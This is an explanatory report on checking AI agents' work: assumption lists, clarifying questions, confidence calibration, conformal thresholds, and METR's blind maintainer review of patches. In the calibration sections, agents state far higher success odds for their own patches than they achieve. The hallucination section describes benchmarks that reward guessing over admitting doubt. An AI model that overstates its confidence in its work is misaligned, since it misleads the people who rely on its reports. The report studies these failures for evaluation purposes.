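The scoring program could recognize a wrong target because the researchers had listed the right one for every task. In normal use, a verification layer has only the request, so it needs another way to find the assumption.

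### Lists of assumptions and preconditions

A verification layer can require the agent to list its assumptions and reject any output that comes without such a list. Where possible, the layer turns each assumption into an executable precondition, a condition that a program tests before the agent acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the stale branch":

| Assumption | Precondition |
|---|---|
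| The user means one particular branch | Exactly one branch has had no changes for 90 days |
| Nobody will lose any work | The main branch contains all of its changes |
| The agent may delete it | The branch isn't on the protected list |
| "Stale" means 90 days without changes | None |

If two branches have been inactive for 90 days, the program stops the run before the agent deletes either. But no program can test the last assumption, because only the user knows the answer and it isn't in the repository. The list also contains only the assumptions the agent has noticed, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment the agents usually noticed none.

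None of these experiments tested executable preconditions, which remain a proposal. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested a related idea, that the agent must deal with a list of open questions before submitting its work. Their agent translates requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. On a benchmark they call BIRD-Lite, the average request contains 3.6 known ambiguities that only the user can resolve. When the agent was free to ask, it got 74.3% of the answers right but asked about only 2.6 ambiguities per request. Some of its right answers may therefore have relied on lucky guesses, which can't be detected by comparing query results.

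Telling the agent to plan its questions first didn't solve the problem. The agent planned an average of 4.1 questions but asked 3.3, because it often became confident after a few answers and forgot the rest. Li and colleagues' system, PlanPool, stores the questions outside the model and blocks the final query until the agent has asked or explicitly dropped each one. This raised the share of ambiguities covered from 80.8% to 87.5%. The share of runs that gave a wrong answer and also left an ambiguity open fell from 10.5% to 8.2%, a difference of about four of the 171 tasks.

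PlanPool's rule is deterministic, but it establishes only that the list is empty. The agent can still drop a question it should have asked, or never think of it. The benchmark also contains only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the answers, so it provides little evidence about harder queries.

### Comparing rival readings

Another check is to carry out the task under two readings and compare the results. In the sales example, a program can compute the average with and without cancelled orders. If both give 84 dollars, the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer and the agent needn't ask. If they give 84 and 71, the manager should see both figures or decide between them.

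The number of runs doubles with each ambiguity that has two readings, so three such ambiguities require 8 runs and four require 16. Someone also has to think of the alternative readings, and a task that changes real systems can only be repeated safely in a sandbox.

Running the same request several times removes the need to name a second reading. Pu and colleagues' labels rely on this, since different end results suggest that the agents filled a gap in different ways. If every run makes the same assumption, however, the results agree. This happened with the requests they discarded as new tasks, where every run reached the same result, which didn't match the original task. Pu and colleagues used these comparisons to build their benchmark and didn't test them as a way to decide whether to accept an agent's work. None of the other experiments tested rival readings for that purpose either.

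### When an agent must ask

A verification layer could also require the agent to ask before any irreversible step, such as a deletion or a payment. This rule depends on the kind of action, so it works even if the agent hasn't noticed that anything is missing. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents ask before actions that depend on an unresolved requirement, but they didn't test such a rule. Ji and colleagues switched confirmation off. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, whose rule required shop customers to confirm changes. Its benefit depended on how strictly the researchers read the policy.

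The rule helps only if the person reads the question. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of these actions may deserve approval, but Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for offering a more automatic mode. A prompt that shows only the command also leaves out the assumption behind it.

The alternative is to let the agent decide when to ask. *Ambig-SWE*, a study of coding agents, divides this into detecting that information is missing, asking a useful question, and using the answer. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, worked on detection. An agent that reports a single confidence score may give a low one because the request is vague or because the task is hard, but only a vague request is a reason to ask. Matsnev therefore has the model report both its confidence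 in the next action and its uncertainty about the request, $u$, at each step. A $u$ of 0 means that the request is fully specified, 0.5 that at least one detail is open, and 1 that critical details are missing. The agent must ask if $u \geq 0.5$.

Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks with five models, after removing details from half of the tasks. The main measure was the F1 score,

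$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the runs with a question in which the request really was incomplete, and $R$ is the share of incomplete requests about which the agent asked. On the household tasks, the average was 0.68, which is 73% higher than with a single confidence score.

But an agent that always asks would do almost as well by this measure. With half of the requests incomplete, it has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, so its F1 score is 0.67. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask, is more informative. It averaged 68% on the household tasks, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks. On the shopping tasks it was about 49%, no better than chance.

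The models also made different mistakes. On the household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's questions concerned incomplete requests, but it failed to ask about half of the incomplete requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 93% of the incomplete requests but also questioned many complete ones. Reporting the extra number may distract the model. Across all the benchmarks, the average success rate was 27.0% when the model reported two numbers and 27.8% with a similar method that used one.

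Other systems have done better on other tests. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask questions, reports that they did so for 85.6% of vague instructions and made the right decision in 84% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), cooperating coding agents outperformed a single agent on tasks with incomplete instructions and asked fewer questions on simple ones.

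### The cost of asking too often

Li and colleagues measured the value of extra questions by telling their agent how many to ask. It got 64.9% of the answers right when told to ask two questions and 88.9% when told to ask ten. In the second case it asked about 9.5 on average, of which 4.8 concerned known ambiguities, 2.9 concerned unimportant details, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer. About half of the questions were wasted. Some of the 4.8 must also have been repetitive, since the average request had only 3.6 ambiguities. Each additional question raised accuracy by about three percentage points, which may be worthwhile for a financial report but not for a quick look at the data.

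Pu and colleagues changed what they told the agent about the user. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 300 runs on shortened MCP-Atlas tasks. The agent achieved 39.3% of the intermediate goals without questions, and the last column shows how much the questions added to that figure.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
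| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |

When told that the user was waiting, the agent asked 80 more questions but gained only 2.3 points. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 62 fewer and lost 6.6 points. The agent thus seems to have asked the more useful questions first, but some of the questions it skipped for a busy user still mattered.

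Models differ widely in how readily they ask questions. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87% of its runs and solved 6.5 percentage points more of the tasks than it did without them. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its runs and gained 4.8 points. Asking often helped much more on the coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs there, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing.

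The simulated users in these experiments respond immediately and already know the missing details. A real user may take hours to reply, or may not yet know the answer. Some of the junior researchers in Wen and colleagues' study may have needed to read a disappointing report before they knew what to add to the question.

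## Experiments on agents' stated confidence

A verification layer could ask an agent how likely its output is to be right, accept the outputs the agent is confident about and send the rest to a person. This works only if the agent is less confident about bad outputs than about good ones. Researchers test this by comparing agents' stated probabilities with the results of a deterministic check, usually a test suite.

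### Three measures on ten patches

Suppose an agent writes ten patches and states a probability of success for each. A test suite then passes four of them.

| Stated probability | Patches | Passed | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 70% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 37 points |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 50 points |

No finite set of runs can test calibration exactly at every probability, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out, so researchers group similar scores into bins, often ten of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

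$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| = 0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.37 + 0.2 \times 0.50 \approx 0.36.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 = \frac{3(0.1)^2 + 2(0.9)^2 + (0.3)^2 + 2(0.7)^2 + 2(0.5)^2}{10} \approx 0.32.$$

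Lower is better for both. The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, while AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The four successes and six failures form 24 pairs. The success has the higher score in 14 of them, and 8 are ties, so

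$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{14 + 8/2}{24} = 0.75.$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is what random scores achieve on average.

Someone who has seen these results could correct the scores by replacing 90%, 70% and 50% with the success rates of 60%, 33% and 0%. They could also state the overall success rate of 40% for every patch.

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
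| Replaced by each group's success rate | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 40% for every patch | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Both corrections remove the calibration error. Neither improves the ranking, and the second destroys it.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and had three models attempt them. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the probability of success. It could read files and the version history but couldn't run code or tests. The researchers collected four kinds of estimate:

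- before the work, from the task and the repository alone
- during the work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps
- after the work, with the finished patch
- after the work, with an instruction to look for bugs first

After the work, the agents predicted success for 73% of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches on average, 77% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 61% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

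| Model | Estimate | Mean estimate minus true rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | before | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | after | 39 points | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 26 points | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | before | 77 points | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | after | 55 points | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 40 points | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | before | 37 points | 0.38 | 0.64 |
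| | after | 34 points | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 20 points | 0.24 | 0.64 |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so some of the patches counted as failures may be sound. This can't explain all of the overconfidence. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and each had wrongly failed a sound patch, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the agents' estimates. Wrong labels would also tend to push the AUROC towards 0.5, so the agents may be somewhat better at telling sound patches from faulty ones than the table shows.

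For all three models, the estimate made before the work discriminated better than the ordinary estimate made afterwards, although it was based on less information. The differences are small and not statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 for the estimate made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for the one made after it.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent first gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix required an exact internal name that it couldn't look up. After it saw a tidy patch, its estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

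Average confidence fell as the agents worked. Between the first quarter and the third quarter of the steps, it dropped from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It fell about equally in runs that later succeeded and runs that later failed, so a supervisor who stopped runs because of falling confidence would have stopped many that would have succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the successful runs. Only Gemini's estimates became better predictors of success, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

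Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether agents are more lenient towards work from their own model. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average confidence of 74% and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini also rated the GPT patches higher than its own, 91% to 72%, so favouring one's own work can't be the general cause of the overconfidence.

### Better calibration without better ranking

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the average cost of a review from 23 to 52 cents. In one case, a patch that turned out to fail added a missing identifier to a list of fields that a library catalogue loads. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, because it followed the data further and found that another function would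 still leave the identifier out of the result.

Instructing the reviewer to look for bugs could reduce calibration error in two ways. The reviewer might find real faults and lower its estimates mainly for bad patches, or it might lower its estimates for all patches, which also reduces the error if most patches fail.

GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on patches that passed (11 points) as on patches that failed (12 points). Kaddour and colleagues reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search, by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary estimates, without any second review. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that converts each stated score into a probability matching past outcomes.

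But the curve only rises, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the order of the patches, and the AUROC stays at 0.58. If a team has time to read 30 of the 100 patches, picking 30 at random would find about 20 of the 65 failures. Picking the 30 with the lowest scores would probably find only a few more, however well calibrated the scores are. The rescaled scores are still useful for estimating how many of the patches will fail.

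For the other two models, the bug search may have added real information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on its failed patches and 5 on its successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. With as few as 22 successes per model, these differences could be due to chance.

Combining estimates can improve their ranking but worsen their calibration. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT-5.2-Codex its best AUROC, 0.68, but also its highest ECE, 0.44. A team could fix the calibration of these scores afterwards with Platt scaling, but no rescaling can recover a ranking that the scores don't contain.

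### Reading confidence from inside the model

A confidence score can also be taken from the probability a language model computes for each token it writes, without asking the agent anything. However, these probabilities are a poor indicator of whether a program works. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared programs by the model CodeLlama that passed their tests with programs that failed. The average token probability was 0.962 for the programs that passed and 0.956 for those that failed. The difference is statistically significant but much too small to predict whether an individual program will pass.

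A model also computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, between reading its input and choosing a token. Researchers can train a probe, a small statistical model, to predict something from them. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) did this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* for three small open models working in a command line, a SQL database and a Python interpreter. Their main probe takes the model's representation at the end of each action, averages these over the run and compresses the result to 64 numbers. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success. They trained the probe on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until they had tested it on every run once.

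This probe had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 in the nine combinations of model and task type, while token probabilities reached 0.45 to 0.70. A stronger method, using 48 features of how token probabilities change during a run, reached 0.58 to 0.80. The probe scored higher than this method in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, a second probe that tracks how the representations change from step to step did best.

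Another score in the results had excellent calibration but no practical use. For DeepSeek-Coder on the Python tasks, the rescaled token probability had an ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52, so it barely distinguished good runs from bad. The probe had a worse ECE of 0.040 and a much better AUROC of 0.78. A team that chose by calibration error alone would pick the token probability over the probe.

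These probes require access to the model's internal numbers, which, as Matsnev points out, most commercial services don't provide. The probes may also be detecting easy tasks rather than good work. Each model attempted each task only once, so the data can't show whether a probe would rank a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates confidence from a stored bank of past runs and needs no access to the model. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, this method had an average AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached 0.78 to 0.85, depending on the model. Some of the advantage over stated confidence may arise because past runs can show which kinds of task an agent tends to fail.

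### Training confidence on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, took up this question directly. He trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state, after each action, the probability that the whole run would succeed. When a run ends with outcome $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), every probability $c$ stated during it earns the reward

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

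This is the Brier score turned into a reward. If the true probability of success is $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (c - p)^2,$$

which is highest when $c = p$. The agent can't gain on average by stating a higher or lower probability than the true one.

Hathidara first trained on recorded runs from three text-based environments. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld (household tasks), from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (text adventures) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop (online shopping). These figures compare steps across all runs, which Hathidara shows can be misleading because failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step more often belongs to a failure. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence in the first two environments. After he controlled for these two quantities, the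 trained confidence still reached 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

He then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Because the agent attempted each task several times, he could separate three reasons why a successful step might score higher than a failed one: the task is easy, the run is near its end, or this particular attempt is going well. To remove the effect of position in the run, he looked only at the first three steps, where the step number doesn't predict the outcome.

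| ALFWorld, first three steps | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| All steps compared with each other | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Tasks compared by their average confidence | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The last row shows no clear improvement. The agent had learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Its confidence was informative from the first step, whereas before training it had stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in a test with random sampling off. In TextWorld, the comparison within tasks improved during the first steps, but part of this gain may come from the agent stating its confidence in the required format more often.

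This kind of score can help a team decide which tasks to give to a person before the agent spends much time on them, but it is little help in choosing the best of five attempts at the same task.

Training also cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara attributes most of this drop to the agent learning the overall success rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always stated 5.7% would have an ECE near zero, and average confidence did fall from 48% to between 8% and 16%. For discrimination, Hathidara relies on other evidence. For example, among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Each of the four versions of the reward had only one training run, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

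### Accepting only above a threshold

Once a score exists, the simplest rule is to accept every output that scores above a threshold and send the others to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs the rule accepts. For the ten patches, a higher threshold reduces both coverage and the share of accepted patches that are wrong:

| Accept from | Coverage | Accepted patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
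| 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% |

How fast the errors fall depends on discrimination. With random scores, the last column would stay near 60% at every threshold.

The right threshold depends on costs. This idea goes back to the computer scientist C. K. Chow, who described an optimal rule for rejecting uncertain classifications in 1970. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the cost of the review and the chance that the expert makes a mistake. Suppose a wrong output costs $C$ if it goes into use, a review costs $V$, and an output is still wrong after review with probability $e$. Accepting an output that is right with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, and reviewing it costs $V + eC$. Accepting is cheaper if

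$$p > 1 - e - \frac{V}{C}.$$

If an error causes 1,000 dollars of damage, a review costs 50 dollars, and the chance of error after review is 10%, an output should be accepted without review when its probability of being correct is above 85%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, but its true success rate was 22%, so the rule would have accepted nearly everything. A team with a fixed number of reviews per day doesn't need calibration, because it only needs to know which outputs are least likely to be correct.

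### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods choose the threshold from past outcomes and guarantee a limit on errors, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The version in *Pause and Reflect* (2026), called conformal risk control, limits how often a system gives a confident wrong answer. It needs a calibration set of $n$ past outputs whose outcomes are known. For each possible threshold, a program counts the outputs that were both accepted and wrong, $k$. It then chooses the lowest threshold for which

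$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest error rate the user will tolerate. The added 1 treats the next output as an error, since nobody knows its outcome yet.

Suppose a team has 99 past patches and sets $\alpha$ to 10%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Accepted and wrong, $k$ | $(k+1)/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 90% | 35 | 9 | 10% |
| 80% | 60 | 24 | 25% |

Of these three, the program chooses 90%. The probability that the next patch is both accepted and wrong is then at most 10%. This probability is calculated over all patches, including rejected ones, so it differs from the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which was 9 of 35 (26%) in the calibration set.

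Even a useless score can therefore satisfy the guarantee. If 60% of patches are wrong and the scores are random, the method can meet the guarantee by accepting about one patch in six, and 60% of those will be wrong. A small calibration set also limits the method. With only the ten patches from the earlier example, $(k+1)/11$ is below 10% only if $k$ is zero. Every threshold that accepts any of the ten accepts at least two faulty ones, so the method would accept nothing.

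The guarantee assumes that the past cases and the next one are exchangeable. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. In practice, the next task must come from the same mix as the earlier ones, and the same agent must do it. A model update or a new kind of project can break the assumption without warning. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a threshold with an overall error rate of 10% could have an error rate of 2% on simple repairs and 18% on difficult ones.

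For questions with a limited number of possible answers, a related method returns a set of answers instead of a verdict. It scores how badly each answer fits the question. According to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), the program computes this score for the right answer to each of $n$ past questions and sets its threshold at the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. With 99 questions and $\alpha$ at 10%, this is the 90th smallest. For a new question, the program keeps every answer that scores at or below the threshold, and this set contains the right answer with at least 90% probability. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several models discuss a question, and the system acts only if one answer remains. Otherwise it passes the remaining answers to a person, who learns more from them than from a message that confidence was below 95%.

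### Scoring that rewards guessing

Agents that rarely admit doubt may be responding to how developers score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint led by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, argues that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the preprint examines give no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, an agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

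*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and an abstention scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score if

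$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{which holds exactly when } p > t.$$

At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Kalai and colleagues also tried a safeguard on four frontier models. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced the number of both wrong and right answers, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out.

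Replies to the argument about incentives mostly accept its simple arithmetic and focus on whether models follow a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on 1,000 factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain less.

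A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90%, but for one version, decisions on up to 40% of the questions broke this rule. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right and asked whether to give it, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. The models were mostly reacting to the wording, but an evaluator who saw abstentions rise to 91% might conclude that they were weighing their confidence against the penalty.

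Larger models respond more to the threshold. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored lower than a model that always abstains. Moon also cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

Developers can also reward abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But a model trained to abstain more won't necessarily follow a threshold it wasn't trained on. When Moon trained one model on two thresholds, the model's decisions at other thresholds were inconsistent.

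A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon had models judge whether their own answers were right, rescaled these judgements against known outcomes and accepted only answers above the threshold. Coverage can only fall as the threshold rises, and at a 50% threshold this method clearly beat the instruction to abstain. But the method relies on future cases resembling past ones. When Moon fitted the rescaling on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many questions about obscure subjects, the program did worse at a 75% threshold than the one-line instruction.

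## Blind comparisons with human reviewers

The experiments on stated confidence mostly assumed that the test results were correct. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into it, may disagree with the tests. Researchers can measure how often this happens by showing maintainers patches that have already passed the tests, without saying whether a person or a model wrote them. This keeps a reviewer's opinion of AI from influencing the decision.

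### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March, METR (2026) published a study of this kind, using patches from SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Two of them work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as in ordinary code review, and either accepted each patch or requested changes.

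Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, only to look for good patches that the tests had wrongly rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They may still have recognized a few from the code's style or from memory.

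METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Under that assumption, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap may reflect that reviewer's standards more than the project's.

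### Adjusting for strict reviewers

These gaps include an adjustment, because the maintainers rejected many human patches too. They accepted only 68% of the 47, although their projects had merged all of them. Reviewers who turn down a third of such patches will presumably turn down some equally good AI patches. METR therefore divides the acceptance rate for AI patches by the rate for human ones. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is

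$$\frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%.$$

The test scores need no adjustment, because all of the human patches pass the tests.

Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points. We can calculate the underlying averages from the two gaps. If the maintainers accepted a share $M$ of the patches, the adjustment raises it by $M/0.68 - M$, which must equal the 10.7-point difference between the gaps, so $M$ is about 23%.

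| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | about 58% | about 23% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | about 58% | about 33% | 24.2 points |

METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing patches were unfit to merge. By these averages, the maintainers rejected about 61% of the passing patches, or 42% after the adjustment.

Dividing by 68% corrects only for good patches that the reviewers rejected. If they also accept 10% of the patches they should reject, a raw acceptance rate of 34% means that (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, of the patches are good enough, not the 50% that dividing by 68% gives. The true gap is then larger than the adjusted one.

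The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. The standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty. Even a gap of 16 points would be substantial, but the study isn't precise enough to justify the decimal in 24.2.

On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones probably needed only small changes. METR therefore repeated the analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way there. After adjustment, the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores.

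### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

For each rejection, the maintainer chose a main reason. Better tests could catch some of these faults but not others.

| Main reason | What was wrong | Could a better test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't solve the issue, or has bugs | Yes, if the specification settles the right behaviour |
| Breaks other code | The patch solves the issue but damages another part of the project | Yes, sometimes with tests the project already has |
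| Code quality | The code is wordy, or doesn't follow the project's standards | Only in part |

Running all of a project's existing tests was enough for Wang and colleagues to catch some patches that break other code. For code quality, a linter (a program that checks code against fixed style rules) can reject bad formatting, but it can't determine whether a new function duplicates one the project already has under another name, or whether the next person will understand it.

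The reasons for rejection also differed between models. The maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's patches failed only on code quality, where the older model's had failed the tests. Acceptance rates alone would hide this progress, and test scores alone would overstate it. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

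The tests also made the opposite error. The 31 patches that had failed covered 27 issues, and for one of these issues (3.7%) the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer considered valid. This sample is too small to show that false rejections are rare, because one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. The result need not conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found faults in at least 16.4% of the benchmark's problems, most of them in tests that reject correct code.

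### Old issues, one attempt and older models

METR does not claim that agents are unable to meet maintainers' standards. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first comments. An agent asked to address the maintainer's objections might have resolved many of them. All the patches also came from a single harness, and better instructions about a project's conventions might have raised the acceptance rate.

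The review also differed from normal practice. Projects usually run continuous integration, which automatically tests and lints each proposed change. This wasn't possible for old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests in the patches, which favoured the agents.

Newer models may do better. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that the study stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear improvement. The study's trend estimates are too uncertain to settle this. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could also be shrinking.

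Nobody seems to have published a replication with models from 2026. The nearest substitute is a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects, and Cognition reports that even the most capable current models struggle to meet this standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, held-out tests and a rubric written by maintainers determine the grade. The rubric covers behaviour, damage to existing functions, style and project conventions.

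This turns part of a maintainer's judgment into something a grader can apply repeatedly. But no maintainer reviews the finished patch afresh, so a fault that the rubric doesn't mention may not be penalized. Cognition designed the benchmark, and Epoch AI rates it "Not enough info".

### The smaller study of 2025

Seven months before the maintainer study, METR's *Research Update* (2025) reported a worse result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the patches and found that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

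| Fault | Among 11 patches that failed the tests | Among 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and types | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside core functionality were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed. Passing therefore gave little information about the rest of the work. With four patches, however, a single case changes a percentage by 25 points. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable. The original developers took an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch, so even an unmergeable patch might have saved them time.

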